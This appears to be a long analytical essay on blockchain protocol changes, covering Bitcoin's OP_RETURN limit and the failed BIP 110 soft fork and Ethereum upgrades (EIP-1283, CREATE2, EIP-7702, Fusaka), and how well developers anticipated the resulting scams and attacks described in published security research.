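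Data transactions on Bitcoin did increase sharply, but they carried tiny messages. *Counting the Leaves*, from Cuny's newsletter Bitcoin Block Space Weekly, reports that the share of block space taken by OP_RETURN transactions rose from around 13% to around 34% in a year. Over a 60-day window, 91% of the OP_RETURN outputs belonged to Alkanes, a system that runs tokens and smart contracts through short messages on Bitcoin. These messages fit within 83 bytes, so the old limit would not have stopped them. Song's forecast of "more garbage onchain" therefore came true, at least for those who regard Alkanes as garbage, but not because of the larger limit. Bitcoin Core 30 also lowered the minimum fee rate at which nodes pass transactions on to 0.1 satoshi per virtual byte, which may have encouraged small messages more than the new size limit did.

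There was also little sign of the intended benefit. Half of the 396 large transactions carried less than 210 bytes, which is the kind of use Poinsot had in mind. But that was only about 200 transactions in nearly five months, so any move away from fake public keys was slow.

### Why large files may have stayed away

The most obvious reason is price. Towns estimated that witness data is cheaper than OP_RETURN above about 143 bytes, so raising the limit made OP_RETURN the cheapest option only for data between about 80 and 143 bytes.

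Andrew Poelstra doubted that price was much of a barrier, because if it were, hardly anyone would use OP_RETURN at all. Towns replied that nearly all existing outputs were small enough for OP_RETURN to be cheaper. Towns's point explains the overall pattern well, but about six in ten of the 396 large transactions were larger than 143 bytes, so their senders paid more than they had to. Some may have wanted OP_RETURN's simpler proof that they had published something, and others may have been testing the new limit or making a point.

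Demand for inscriptions was also far below its 2023 peak, so this period is weak evidence of what people would store during a boom. Many nodes were probably still enforcing the old limit too, since Poinsot had expected wide adoption to take about a year. That matters less, because a transaction can reach a miner even if only some nodes relay it.

Cuny's count also covered a short period. Inscriptions didn't take off until about fourteen months after Taproot, so a search after four months would presumably have found almost nothing. Fourteen months after Bitcoin Core 30 is December 2026, but Cuny's count stops in May. The lag could well be shorter this time, since inscriptions needed a new format and a new market, while large OP_RETURN outputs could use existing ones.

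So far, the prediction of a flood of large outputs is a "false alarm". The developers' argument gives some reason to expect it to remain one, but that argument depends on the witness discount, which several critics want to abolish. If they succeeded while the OP_RETURN limit stayed at 100,000 bytes, people would lose their main reason to store large files in witness data instead of outputs.

Counting transactions cannot test another of the critics' fears. CryptoSlate's *Why developers are calling latest Bitcoin code "malware"* quotes an opponent who argued that the new limit was large enough for images of child abuse, which every node would then store. Poinsot answered that anyone could already do this for a few dozen dollars. Cuny, who wants the old limit back, compares the risk to a house fire, which people insure against because it cannot be undone, even though it is rare. By this reasoning,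 a count of 396 transactions is not reassuring, because a single one could do the damage. Poinsot's reply is still a good argument against restoring the old limit, because people could still send such data directly to miners.

### What BIP 110 would have restricted

In December 2025, critics of storing data on Bitcoin formally proposed a soft fork that would turn limits on data into rules of the network. Miners could then no longer include oversized data, even if paid to. dathonohm drafted the proposal, BIP 110, from Luke Dashjr's original version. The rules would have applied for about a year and exempted coins received before the rules took effect.

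| Rule | Data it targets | Other uses at risk |
|---|---|---|
| No item of data above 256 bytes (the limit is 520) | Files in witness data | Deployment of new Alkanes contracts |
| No "if" instruction in Taproot scripts | Inscriptions, which sit in a skipped branch | Some scripts that wallets generate with a tool called Miniscript |
| At most 128 alternative scripts per output, if evenly arranged | Data hidden in the tree of scripts | BitVM, which needs very many scripts |
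| OP_RETURN outputs up to 83 bytes, all others up to 34 | Large OP_RETURN outputs and oversized scripts | No current use known to dathonohm |
| No use of fields and instructions reserved for upgrades | Data of unlimited size in undefined fields | Any upgrade that needs them within the year |

Some people could also have lost access to money. Suppose two parties sign a transaction in advance that pays into a Taproot output, and the only script that can later release the coins contains an "if". If the payment confirmed during the year of restrictions, the coins would stay frozen until the rules expired. The owner could lose them altogether if another party could meanwhile spend them in an unexpected way. dathonohm considered this very unlikely but admitted that nobody could rule it out.

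The proposal set the limit at 256 bytes because modern compression can fit an image into 300 to 400. Users could still cut a file into smaller pieces. A 100 kB image would need 391 pieces instead of 193, but the fee would rise by only about 1% if the user followed each piece with an instruction to discard it. The proposal states that it cannot stop determined users, and much of its case is that the limit would send "a clear message" that Bitcoin does not support storage. It would not have removed any file already on the ledger.

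### How the reversal failed

Bitcoin's standard procedure for soft forks requires 95% of the blocks in a 2,016-block period (about two weeks) to signal support. BIP 110 lowered the threshold to 55%, on the grounds that the matter was urgent and the change temporary. If miners had not reached 55% by block 961,632, nodes running the new rules would start rejecting every block that did not signal support.

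In the last period before the deadline, 51 of 2,016 blocks (2.5%) signalled support for BIP 110, as Di Salvo reported in *BIP-110 Fork Stalls at Two Blocks as Bitcoin Miners Refuse to Follow*. b10c's *BIP-110 monitoring stream* recorded the split on 8 August 2026. At 19:36 UTC a miner found block 961,632 without the signal, and BIP 110 nodes rejected it. At 20:12 a supporter found a rival block with the signal, which started a separate chain. The second block on that chain came at 21:49, when the main chain was already five blocks ahead.

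The breakaway chain stalled at two blocks when Roughnecks, the mining group that had found both, quit. Bitcoin adjusts mining difficulty only once every 2,016 blocks, so the chain still had a difficulty set for the whole network, though almost nobody was mining on it. According to The Defiant's *BIP-110 Bitcoin Fork Stalls at Two Blocks as Its Only Miner Quits*, the chain needed 2,015 more blocks before the difficulty could fall. Estimates of how long that would take ranged from under a year to decades. The mining pool Ocean, where Dashjr is chief technology officer, promised to compensate miners whose machines had worked on the breakaway chain, some perhaps without knowing it.

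Another developer proposed marking BIP 110 as closed. Greg Tonoski, the critic of inscriptions who had argued with Poelstra, objected that the upgrade was active. He estimated that 18,000 nodes enforced it and said he was still accepting payments on its chain. Murch (2026), in *BIP 110*, answered that the network had rejected the soft fork and that the stalled chain was now a separate coin. Running a node costs little, so the node count is weak evidence of support, and without miners the nodes had no new blocks to accept.

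### Did miners reject the goal or the method?

People had objected to the goal before BIP 110. In 2025, instagibbs argued that no reliable pattern identifies "bad data", so filters would start an endless contest with the people evading them and might confiscate users' money. In an open letter that June, 31 Bitcoin Core developers wrote that a censorship-resistant system will inevitably have uses that some people dislike. A participant in the discussion of the code change added that if node operators got used to filtering images, governments could press them to filter payments too.

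Michael Saylor, a prominent bitcoin investor, and Adam Back, the head of Blockstream, both publicly opposed BIP 110. According to Di Salvo, they objected less to limiting data than to an activation method that risked a split. Under the standard threshold, BIP 110 would have failed to activate, and its supporters could have tried again without anyone mining on a dead chain.

We can't tell from the 2.5% which of these views is right. A miner might refuse to signal to keep earning fees from inscriptions, to protect customers' coins, or to stay off a chain that was likely to lose. The vote shows that miners would not accept this package, but they might have received a permanent size limit with a 95% threshold differently. That limit would also have come late. dathonohm urged the community to resist data storage before it became "load-bearing", but by 2026 Alkanes and BitVM already depended on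 the features that BIP 110 restricted.

### BIP 441 and the next limit

During this dispute, other developers drafted a proposal to relax another limit. *Restoration of disabled script (Tapleaf 0xC2)*, or BIP 441, became public in September 2025 and is still a draft. It would restore fifteen instructions that Bitcoin removed in 2010 because attackers could use them to overload nodes. To make them useful, it would raise the maximum size of a single data item from 520 bytes to 4,000,000. Both changes would use a new version number for Taproot scripts, one of the reserved features that BIP 110 was meant to block.

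The draft's rationale concerns computing time and memory. Each instruction would use part of a fixed budget, so no script could keep a node busy for too long. All items together could occupy at most 8,000,000 bytes. The draft justifies the new maximum by describing a script that needs to examine an entire transaction as "a foreseeable use case". It does not mention inscriptions, spam or stored files.

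This is close to Wuille's reasoning when he dropped the limit on script size in 2019. The direct effect on storage would again be small. Cutting a 100 kB image into 193 pieces adds about 0.6% to its size, so a user who could insert it whole would save almost nothing in fees. The main gain would be convenience, but that was also Taproot's main contribution to inscriptions, and BIP 110's supporters object particularly to files stored on the ledger in one piece.

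The designers probably knew about the dispute over stored data, since they thank Towns and Murch, who both know it well. They may have left it out of the draft because they agree with Wuille that the limit on block size already contains the harm. They may also have discussed storage on the mailing list or in BIP 440, the companion proposal that defines the computing budget. But under Bitcoin's current process, authors are asked to record important objections, and this one was well known by September 2025. A short paragraph estimating how the new maximum would affect people who store files would have given later reviewers a forecast to check.

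## What happened when Ethereum developers were warned before release?

Ethereum's developers learned of a specific danger before release in three cases, but changed their plans in only one. In January 2019 they postponed an upgrade because Ethereum Improvement Proposal (EIP) 1283, which cut storage fees, would have exposed existing smart contracts to theft. A few weeks later they released CREATE2, a new way of creating contracts, although critics had explained how scammers could use it. In May 2025 they released EIP-7702, which lets ordinary accounts behave like contracts, although the proposal already included warnings about abuse.

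### The fee change that delayed an upgrade

EIP-1283 and CREATE2 were both part of Constantinople, an upgrade due in mid-January 2019. EIP-1283 was a discount for contracts that change the same stored value more than once in a transaction.

Users pay for computation in units called gas. Before Constantinople, every change to a stored value cost at least 5,000 gas. When a contract paid someone with the usual commands, "transfer" or "send", it passed on only 2,300 gas. If the recipient was also a contract, that was enough gas to run a few instructions but not to change a stored value. Programmers relied on this limit to prevent re-entrancy, in which the recipient calls back into the paying contract before that contract has finished. The DAO attacker of 2016 stole ether this way. EIP-1283 lowered the cost of a repeated change to 200 gas, so a recipient could make one with the 2,300 gas it received.

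The contract auditing firm ChainSecurity published the problem on 15 January. ChainSecurity's *Constantinople enables new Reentrancy Attack* (2019) included working code for a contract that was safe under the old fees and open to theft under the new ones. In this contract, two partners deposit money and agree on how to split it. Suppose an attacker controls both partners and deposits 10 ether:

1. The attacker sets the split so that the first partner gets 100%, and asks for payment.
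2. The contract sends 10 ether to the first partner, which is also a contract.
3. On receiving the money, the first partner changes the split to 0%.
4. The paying contract continues, works out the second partner's share from the new split, and sends another 10 ether, which belongs to other users.

Developers learned of the flaw one day before Constantinople's planned release, according to ITPro's *Critical fund-stealing flaw delays major Ethereum upgrade*. They announced a delay with less than 24 hours to go, and three days later moved the upgrade to late February, as The Next Web's *Ethereum devs reschedule Constantinople hard fork for late Feb* (2019) reported. Constantinople was then released without EIP-1283, so this case is labeled "caught".

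Earlier reviewers had missed the problem because they looked for errors in the new code, which had none. MyCrypto, a wallet company cited by CriptoNoticias, explained that the proposal had passed technical inspection by the developers and by Geth and Parity, two teams that write Ethereum's software. The danger arose only when the new code was combined with contracts that other people had already deployed.

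Very few of those contracts were vulnerable. ChainSecurity's first scan found none. After the delay, it searched again with the security firm Trail of Bits and the researcher Tomasz Kolinko, inspecting several hundred suspicious contracts by hand. In most of these, only a privileged user such as the owner could have carried out the attack. They found one vulnerable contract, with copies at four addresses. ChainSecurity stressed that the search was not exhaustive, but the delay may have prevented very little theft.

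Some participants in *Remediations for EIP-1283 reentrancy bug*, a discussion on the developers' forum, wanted to keep EIP-1283. One proposed searching thoroughly for vulnerable contracts in active use. If there were none, developers would release EIP-1283 unchanged and tell programmers to stop relying on the 2,300 gas limit. Another argued that the limit's protective effect was "only implied, not explicitly stated", so preserving it would gain nothing if nobody depended on it. ChainSecurity replied that nobody could check every contract against every property its author had relied on, and that developers should avoid changing how deployed contracts behave.

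ChainSecurity's warning probably succeeded because anyone could run the demonstration, so it was hard to dispute that the attack worked. The possible victims had also followed accepted practice and could not edit contracts they had already deployed. Dropping EIP-1283 only meant that users went without a discount.

### How CREATE2 let people replace a contract

The delay gave people several more weeks to study the rest of Constantinople. A security auditor pointed out in Consensys Diligence's *Newsletter 16* that without the delay, the public discussion of CREATE2 might easily have come after the change was permanent.

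Normally, a new contract's address depends on its creator's address and a counter that rises by one with each contract created. CREATE2 instead derives the address from the creator's address, a number the creator chooses, and a fingerprint of the initialisation code. People can therefore agree on a contract, send money to its future address, and put the contract on the ledger only if they need it. This was useful for state channels, in which users exchange many payments privately and settle the result on Ethereum.

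Initialisation code is a short program that produces the contract's code. The same program can produce different contracts at different times, for instance by copying whatever another contract currently holds. Ethereum also had an instruction named SELFDESTRUCT, with which a contract deletes itself. Together these allowed a fraud:

1. A swindler uses CREATE2 to deploy a harmless contract.
2. Users inspect it and give it permission to move their tokens.
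3. The contract deletes itself.
4. The swindler runs the same initialisation code again, which now produces a thieving contract at the same address, where the users' permissions are still valid.

Before CREATE2, people who had read a contract's code could tell whether its behaviour could change later. In February 2019, the developer Jason Carver opened a forum thread, *Potential security implications of CREATE2? (EIP-1014)*, after asking around and finding that many contract programmers did not know this would stop being true. Another developer, holiman, had also asked around. He believed that most people in the core developers' chat understood the effects of CREATE2, but that the ordinary developers and auditors it would affect often did not.

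### Why developers released CREATE2 anyway

Participants in the thread proposed several remedies, and others quickly found problems with them.

| Proposed remedy | Objection |
|---|---|
| Restrict what initialisation code can read | The code could still produce one contract before a certain block and another after it |
| Never reuse an address that has held a contract | Nodes would have to remember every deleted contract |
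| Keep a deleted contract's counter, which would block reuse of its address | This changed the network's rules, and there was no time left |
| Check a fingerprint of the contract's code before dealing with it | The same code could return with different balances in storage |
| Remove CREATE2 from the upgrade | State channels would have to wait |

The Ethereum developer Nick Johnson suggested keeping the counter. Consensys Diligence's author found the idea compelling and was beginning to think that CREATE2's side effects were "excessively dangerous". But one participant in the thread wrote that it was too late to change CREATE2 before Constantinople, so removing it was "pretty much our only option". Others opposed removing or delaying it, arguing that auditors could learn what to look for and that contracts with replaceable parts had existed for years.

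Another participant wrote that CREATE2 was "definitely happening", so the best course was to help with "the education campaign". A critic summed up this position as "it's Swiss cheese, but let's just educate everybody". Even people who favoured education expected it to lag behind the upgrade. Developers released CREATE2 without a fix, so the label is "accepted".

The warning about CREATE2 was roughly as concrete as the one about EIP-1283, but it concerned contracts that did not exist yet and that users could avoid. CREATE2 was also more valuable than EIP-1283's fee discount, because many people saw state channels as a way to make Ethereum handle more payments. These differences may explain why developers made the opposite decision.

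### What people did with CREATE2

Some participants welcomed the ability to replace a contract. A developer called 0age released a tool for making "metamorphic" contracts, and others suggested using them for cheaper software updates and for wallets that owners could rebuild at the same address.

The predictions of fraud were specific. One participant imagined a team that gets its code audited and "forgets" to mention that it will deploy the code with CREATE2. Carver described a variant that was harder to detect. A swindler uses CREATE2 to deploy a contract, which then creates a second contract in the ordinary way. The swindler deletes both and redeploys the first, which resets its counter. The next contract it creates therefore gets the second one's old address and can contain any code.

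In May 2023, a little over four years after the warning, an attacker used Carver's variant against Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from and whose token holders vote on changes. Dedaub's *Removal of SELFDESTRUCT* (2023) explains that the attacker submitted a proposal and, after it passed, replaced the contract that would carry it out. A casual reader had no reason to suspect this was possible, because that contract had been created in the ordinary way and only the contract that created it had been made with CREATE2.

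One critic in the thread predicted that somebody would exploit CREATE2 "in a big and spectacular way", and another expected a disaster on the scale of the DAO. Dedaub, a security firm working for the Ethereum Foundation, counted 735 replacements of established contracts between mid-2022 and May 2023. Contracts used CREATE2 about 8.5 million times in that period. Most of the addresses with repeated replacements seemed to belong to trading bots. The predicted disaster therefore looks like a "false alarm", though Dedaub didn't count losses. Four and a half years after the release, someone in the thread asked how much people had lost, and the next post gave sample code but no figure.

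A different use of CREATE2 caused one of the larger known losses. *Ethereum's CREATE2* (Vanunu, Barda and Zaikin, 2024) describes a victim who lost $3.5 million in January 2024 after giving an address permission to move tokens. No contract existed at that address yet, so security tools that judge contracts by their history had no history to check. The thief deployed the contract 22 seconds after the victim gave permission and took the tokens.

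The thief used CREATE2 for its stated purpose, dealing with a contract before it exists, and did not need to delete or replace one. In 2019 a participant in the thread had listed a privacy benefit of this: outsiders could not tell whether a CREATE2 address would ever hold a contract. Nobody in the thread pointed out that security tools could not tell either, and Consensys Diligence did not raise it. On this evidence, the label is "missed". The discussion scrutinized the strange side effect of CREATE2 much more than its main function.

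### The restriction of 2024

In 2024 the Cancun upgrade stopped people from replacing established contracts on Ethereum. One of its changes, EIP-6780, lets a contract delete itself only in the transaction that created it. Otherwise, SELFDESTRUCT pays out the contract's ether and leaves the code in place. Thieves can still trick people into approving an empty address, because that method doesn't depend on deletion.

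According to the forum discussion of *EIP-6780*, the change was meant to prepare for a new way of storing Ethereum's data, in which a node would not know where to find all of a deleted contract's entries. Johnson's suggestion could have protected users from fraud in 2019, but they got that protection five years later, as a by-product of this change.

By 2024 some projects depended on being able to replace their contracts. One team wrote that its contracts could not be altered and that EIP-6780 would lock up users' funds indefinitely. The company Socket.tech had used deletion as an emergency stop, but had planned for the change. Dedaub estimated that EIP-6780 would leave over 98% of the creations and deletions it had observed unaffected, so the damage was limited, though it could still be severe for the few projects affected. Those projects would have avoided the problem if developers had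 blocked replacement from the start.

Dedaub also found no significant change in how often people used these instructions together, and concluded that awareness alone would not deter developers. This is a weak test of the education campaign because the campaign aimed to help users and auditors recognise replaceable contracts. The Tornado Cash vote is better evidence, since the voters were approving code with power over their own service and had strong reason to check it. But it is only one case, and there is no count of the frauds that alert auditors prevented.

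### What EIP-7702's authors warned about

An ordinary Ethereum account belongs to whoever holds its private key, a secret number used to sign transactions. Under EIP-7702, the holder can sign an authorization that makes the account run a chosen contract's code. This arrangement is called a delegation. *EIP-7702* (Buterin, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) gives three purposes for it: combining several actions in one transaction, letting someone else pay the fees, and issuing keys with limited powers, such as permission to spend 1% of the balance per day.

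Anyone can submit a signed authorization to the network. In the first draft, the delegation ended with the transaction. A later draft made it last until the owner changes it, to encourage people to adopt full wallet programs instead of one-off scripts. A lasting delegation can also act on money that reaches the account later, which became important to thieves.

Buterin and colleagues wrote that the code an account delegates to has "unrestricted access to the account" and that few users could reasonably check it. They therefore said that wallets had no safe way to let websites propose delegations, and made it "the duty of the wallet" not to allow it.

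The developers also knew that EIP-7702 would weaken some existing contracts. These contracts accept calls only from an ordinary account acting directly, partly to keep out attackers who borrow large sums and manipulate prices within one transaction. Under EIP-7702, an account can delegate to a program, run it, and still pass this check. The developers looked for contracts that relied on the check but did not claim to have found them all. They judged the risk acceptable because experts already discouraged relying on the check and miners could get around it.

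EIP-1283 would have caused the same kind of harm as EIP-7702, by removing a protection that deployed contracts relied on. But developers would have lost only a gas discount by giving up EIP-1283. With EIP-7702, the simplest way to preserve the old check would have made basic batching impossible, and batching was one of the upgrade's main purposes.

Pectra, the upgrade containing EIP-7702, took effect on 7 May 2025. *Revealing the Dark Side of Smart Accounts* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) later found 124 malicious contracts that exploited this weakness in other contracts, and estimated that vulnerable contracts held about $10.1 million. This harm is labeled "accepted".

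### How much of the use was theft?

Most of the public alarm concerned sweepers, contracts that immediately send a thief any ether an account receives. Wintermute, a cryptocurrency trading firm, reported within weeks of the release that over 97% of delegations went to sweepers. Huang and colleagues tied over 63% of authorization transactions to attacks on account holders. They found 924 malicious contracts of all kinds and losses of 2,362,848 US dollars. In *Who Swept My ETH?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a much longer period on Ethereum and classified about 70% of delegations as malicious.

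These percentages have different denominators (transactions, delegations and accounts). One transaction can carry hundreds of delegations, and one account can delegate repeatedly. Li and colleagues report the figures needed to calculate all three percentages for the same period.

| What is counted | Networks and period | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|
| Delegations, by Wintermute's count | First weeks after release | over 97% |
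| Authorization transactions, by Huang and colleagues' count | Seven networks, to 15 July 2025 | over 63% |
| Delegations, by Li and colleagues' count | Ethereum, May 2025 to February 2026 | 70% |
| The same, without October 2025 | Ethereum | 44% |
| Transactions containing the delegations | Ethereum, May 2025 to February 2026 | 30% |
| Accounts that ever delegated to a sweeper | Ethereum, May 2025 to February 2026 | 33% |

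October 2025 has a large effect on the share because thieves submitted about 3.3 million malicious delegations that month in only 81,545 transactions, or roughly 40 per transaction. The share was also lower in the first week. The Block's *Smart wallet adoption surges with over 11,000 EIP-7702 authorizations on Ethereum* (2025) reported that a contract belonging to the exchange WhiteBIT drew 5,300 of that week's authorizations, so sweepers received at most a little more than half.

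The studies also differ in which contracts they count as malicious. Li and colleagues counted a contract as a sweeper only if they had seen it steal ether at least once, and ignored thefts of other tokens. Huang and colleagues analysed the contracts' code as well as their transactions, and the losses they report include those from attacks on other contracts.

These percentages don't measure how much people lost. The total loss in Huang and colleagues' data comes to about one dollar per malicious authorization transaction. In Li and colleagues' data, 607,694 accounts had delegated to a sweeper, but fewer than 1% of them (5,745) lost any ether. The thieves took 122.98 ether in ten months and spent up to 48.14 ether on delegation fees.

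### How much harm did EIP-7702 add?

Someone who has stolen a private key can empty the account without EIP-7702. Before EIP-7702, thieves could also take later payments by running a program that watched the account and immediately moved any new money. An EIP-7702 sweeper does this more reliably because it acts within the same transaction as the payment. For accounts with stolen keys, EIP-7702 therefore added only the losses that the older programs would have missed, which may be a small part of the total.

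Several of Li and colleagues' findings suggest that thieves usually had the accounts' private keys. Every new delegation needs a fresh signature, yet the average affected account made almost eight malicious delegations, and after 83.5% of malicious delegations, the account's next delegation was also to a sweeper. Phished owners probably wouldn't sign that often, but rival thieves with copies of the same key would. In addition, 17,090 transactions each delegated at least 50 accounts to the same sweeper.

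In one extreme case, the private key was public for an account holding 3,481.63 USDT, a token pegged to the dollar. The issuer had frozen the tokens, but people who didn't know this sent ether to the account to pay the fee for withdrawing them, and sweepers took the ether. This scam is old, but EIP-7702 made it more efficient. Thieves competing for the account delegated it to sweepers 96,745 times, and 28% of all recorded attacks involved this account.

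There is much less direct proof that keys were leaked. Li and colleagues compared their data with a published collection of exposed keys and could match only 250,520 of October's malicious delegations, or about 8%. The owners of the remaining accounts may have lost their keys in ways nobody has documented, or may have signed something they did not understand. Li and colleagues also note that account owners submitted only 81 of the 4.7 million malicious delegations themselves. This does not prove that the others came from leaked keys, because a phisher who has obtained a signature can submit it too.

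EIP-7702 clearly adds harm when the owner still controls the key and a thief tricks them into signing. Huang and colleagues assumed this kind of attack and excluded stolen keys from their threat model. In the incidents they observed, victims had typically visited phishing sites or copied transaction data from untrusted sources. *EIP-7702 Phishing Attack* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed in experiments that one signed authorization gives an attacker lasting control over the whole account, whereas earlier phishing methods required the victim to approve a harmful transaction. If the authorization is valid on every network, the attacker may be able to reuse it on other networks.

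Soon after the release, an article warned that hackers could drain a wallet with a single signature, but Blockworks called the reality "less dramatic". Qi and colleagues' experiments support the claim that one signature can be enough. It is unclear how often thieves obtain such a signature, because no study separates phished accounts from those with stolen keys.

Other people can lose money too. Someone who pays wages into a hijacked account has signed nothing, but the payment goes to the thief.

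Delegations that owners are tricked into signing are labeled "accepted" because Buterin and colleagues described the danger, gave no estimate of its scale, and relied on wallets to prevent it. Their proposal does not discuss thieves attaching sweepers to accounts with leaked keys, so that use is labeled "missed". This label is based on the proposal alone, not the long discussions around it.

### When can developers leave the remedy to wallets and users?

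One participant in the CREATE2 thread wrote that anybody who uses a contract is responsible for making sure it does what they expect. But another thought that developers should fix a design flaw "without shifting that burden to the user/developer/auditor".

Defenders of the first view can point out that anyone can publish anything on Ethereum, so users must protect themselves against swindlers anyway. Developers cannot remove every feature that a swindler might use. There were also practical precautions in 2019. People could deploy contracts through another contract that would not use the same address twice, and a website for inspecting Ethereum began to mark contracts that had returned after deletion.

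But most users could not have checked for themselves whether a contract was permanent. This required tracing its creator, the creator's creator, and so on back to an ordinary account. An earlier audit was no longer enough unless the auditor had done this, and a swindler could replace the contract just before a user's transaction arrived. The remedy therefore depended on a small number of auditors and websites.

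Giving the job to wallets is more reasonable, because a few companies can protect millions of people. A participant in the forum discussion of *EIP-7702* objected that a wallet would have to analyse every possible behaviour of a contract to detect a risky delegation. A wallet can avoid this by allowing delegations only to contracts its developers already trust. Blocking known sweepers would also help, since seven contracts received about 80% of the malicious delegations on Ethereum, but thieves can cheaply deploy new ones.

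Buterin and colleagues could not make wallets do any of this. Huang and colleagues report that common wallets may show only a phrase such as "upgrade account", without the contract's address or code. A thief who has the private key signs with other software, so the victim's wallet can't prevent the theft. A wallet rule was a sensible defense against phishing, but the designers also needed to consider what people with stolen keys would do.

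Developers are least justified in leaving the fix to others when the people at risk cannot act. Owners of contracts that EIP-1283 endangered could not rewrite them, so warning them would often have been useless. The same assumption about 2,300 gas came up again before Cancun, when ChainSecurity's *TSTORE Low Gas Reentrancy* (2023) warned that a new kind of temporary storage would need so little gas that a recipient could change it during a payment. This time the direct danger was to contracts that used the new storage, and nobody had deployed any yet. Relying on education was more reasonable than it would have been in 2019 because programmers could still take the warning into account.

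Even a reasonable decision to rely on users needs a later check. With CREATE2, developers could have agreed to count how many contracts had been replaced and how many thefts had been reported after a year, and to block replacement if educating users wasn't working. Blocking it then would probably have broken fewer projects than the 2024 restriction did.

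## Could the scams that followed Ethereum's fee cut have been calculated in advance?

Seven months after releasing EIP-7702, Ethereum's developers released Fusaka, an upgrade meant mainly to help other networks that run on top of Ethereum. Fees on Ethereum itself fell sharply, and scammers began sending several times as many fraudulent transfers. They had been running this scam, known as address poisoning, since late 2022, and researchers had already published its costs and revenue.

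### How address poisoning works

An Ethereum address is a string of 40 characters. Most wallets show only the first and last few, and people often copy an address from their list of past payments. A scammer watches for a payment, generates an address with the same beginning and end as the recipient's, and plants it in the payer's list. If the payer later copies the wrong entry, the money goes to the scammer and nobody can reverse the payment.

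*Blockchain Address Poisoning* (Tsuchiya, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to plant the lookalike address. The scammer can send the victim a tiny payment from it. The scammer can also record a transfer of zero tokens from the victim to the lookalike, so that the victim seems to have paid it before. Popular token contracts allow anyone to do this. Or the scammer can create a counterfeit token with a familiar name and fake a transfer of any amount.

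The largest known theft of this kind since the upgrade took 26 minutes. According to Bitquery's *Address poisoning on Ethereum* (2026), a trader sent a test payment of 50 USDT on 19 December 2025 to an address it had paid many times. Within 15 minutes, a scammer planted two entries in the trader's transaction history from a lookalike address, which matched only the first three and last four characters of the real one. The trader then sent the lookalike 49,999,950 USDT. The test payment, normally a sensible precaution, had given the scammer something to imitate.

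### What Fusaka changed

Fusaka took effect on 3 December 2025. According to the Ethereum Foundation's *Fusaka Mainnet Announcement* (2025), its main purpose was to make room for more data from layer 2 networks, which process transactions separately and record the results on Ethereum. Nodes would check samples of this data instead of downloading all of it, and fees on layer 2 networks could fall.

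The upgrade also raised the default limit on computation per block from 45 million to 60 million units of gas. This affects fees on Ethereum itself, because the network adjusts the basic price of gas after every block:

new price = old price × (1 + (gas used − target) ÷ (8 × target))

The target is half the limit, so it rose from 22.5 million to 30 million gas. If people had kept using 22.5 million per block, the price would have dropped by about 3% every 12 seconds and reached a sixth of its old level in eleven minutes. The price stops falling only when low fees attract enough extra use to reach the target. It was fairly clear that the price would fall, but nobody could calculate how far without knowing how users would respond.

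The official guide to the upgrade, *Ethereum's highly anticipated Fusaka upgrade went live on December 3, 2025*, nevertheless said that "no significant change is expected" in Ethereum's own fees. By the formula, fees would have stayed roughly the same only if demand at the old price had grown by a third. Before the release, Consensys, which develops Ethereum software, promised "faster service and lower fees" in *Ethereum accelerated* (2025).

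Gas prices fell sixfold, according to the independent researcher Andrey Sergeenkov, cited in The Defiant's *Fusaka Upgrade Fuels Record Address Poisoning on Ethereum* (2026). The average fee per transaction, which also depends on how much computation each transaction uses, fell from about $0.50 to $0.20, according to The Defiant's *Ethereum L1 Activity Exceeds L2s, But Researchers Point to ‘Address Poisoning’*.

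### The break-even condition

A poisoning transfer pays, on average, when

p × L > c

where p is the chance that it leads to a theft, L is the average theft, and c is the cost of the transfer.

Tsuchiya and colleagues supplied all three numbers in January 2025. Between July 2022 and June 2024 they found 17,365,954 poisoning transfers on Ethereum, which led to 1,738 thefts worth $79,344,412. So the chance that a transfer led to a theft, p, was about 1 in 10,000, and the average loss per theft, L, was about $45,650. Each transfer cost about a dollar and brought in $4.57 on average.

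Poisoning was therefore profitable well before Fusaka. One group had spent $2.7 million on transfers and taken $29 million. The busiest group made less profit, spending $8.4 million to take $12.5 million. These earlier figures are hard to reconcile with the claim in Coin Metrics' *Ethereum’s Post Fusaka Activity Surge* that the fee cut made mass poisoning economically viable "for the first time".

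A sixfold fee cut lowers c from $1 to about 17 cents. If p and L stay the same, the results are:

| | Transfer costs $1 | Transfer costs 17 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit per transfer | $3.57 | $4.40 |
| Smallest average theft that covers the cost | $10,000 | about $1,700 |
| Result if every theft were $2,160, the median | loss of 78 cents | profit of 5 cents |

The fee cut hardly changes the profit on the average transfer, but it makes many more people worth targeting. A scammer who caught only median victims would have lost money at the old fee but would make a small profit at the new one. The calculation therefore predicts more transfers and more small thefts.

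### Why the average is a weak guide

The average of $4.57 depends heavily on a few victims. The 30 largest thefts made up 67% of the losses on Ethereum, and the largest alone was $20 million. Tsuchiya and colleagues counted only thefts of major stablecoins, which are tokens pegged to the dollar, so they left out a theft of about $68 million in another token in May 2024, though the thief later returned the money.

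| Thefts included | Average loss per transfer |
|---|---|
| All in the study | $4.57 |
| All except the largest | $3.42 |
| All except the 30 largest | $1.49 |
| All, plus the theft of May 2024 | $8.48 |

Counting more kinds of token leaves the question open. In *The Anatomy of Address Poisoning on Ethereum*, Dau, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) covered a hundred tokens from November 2022 to May 2025 and found losses of $166.31 million, about twice the earlier figure. But they also found over 56 million poisoning transfers, so the average loss per transfer falls to $2.95.

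All these averages exceed the old cost of a dollar, so it is fairly safe to conclude that poisoning was profitable. A forecast of losses over two months would be unreliable, because the total depends on whether one very rich person makes a mistake in that time.

### What the cheaper BNB chain showed

BNB Chain uses the same address format as Ethereum, but a poisoning transfer there cost about one cent. Over the same two years, Tsuchiya and colleagues found 252.7 million poisoning transfers on it, nearly 15 times as many as on Ethereum. They concluded that the scam was more common where fees were lower. They presented the study at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, so this comparison was public before Fusaka.

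Anyone who expected Ethereum's fees to fall sixfold could have made a rough forecast by comparing Ethereum with BNB chain, where fees were a hundred times lower and there were 15 times as many scam transfers. At that rate, a sixfold cut would nearly triple the number of scam transfers on Ethereum. This estimate is probably too low, because victims on BNB chain had much less to lose, and the median theft there was $85.

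Another approach is to assume that scammers compete for a fixed number of careless people. Each added transfer then lowers the average return, and scammers keep adding transfers until that return falls to the cost of sending one. Under this assumption, a sixfold fee cut would lead to six times as many transfers. There was good evidence of such competition. In 79% of the successful attacks on Ethereum, more than one lookalike address had targeted the victim. On BNB chain, where sending was cheap, transfers brought in only 1.8 cents each.

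Together these methods predict three to six times as many transfers. But both use the size of the fee cut as an input, and a reader who trusted the official guide would have expected almost no cut.

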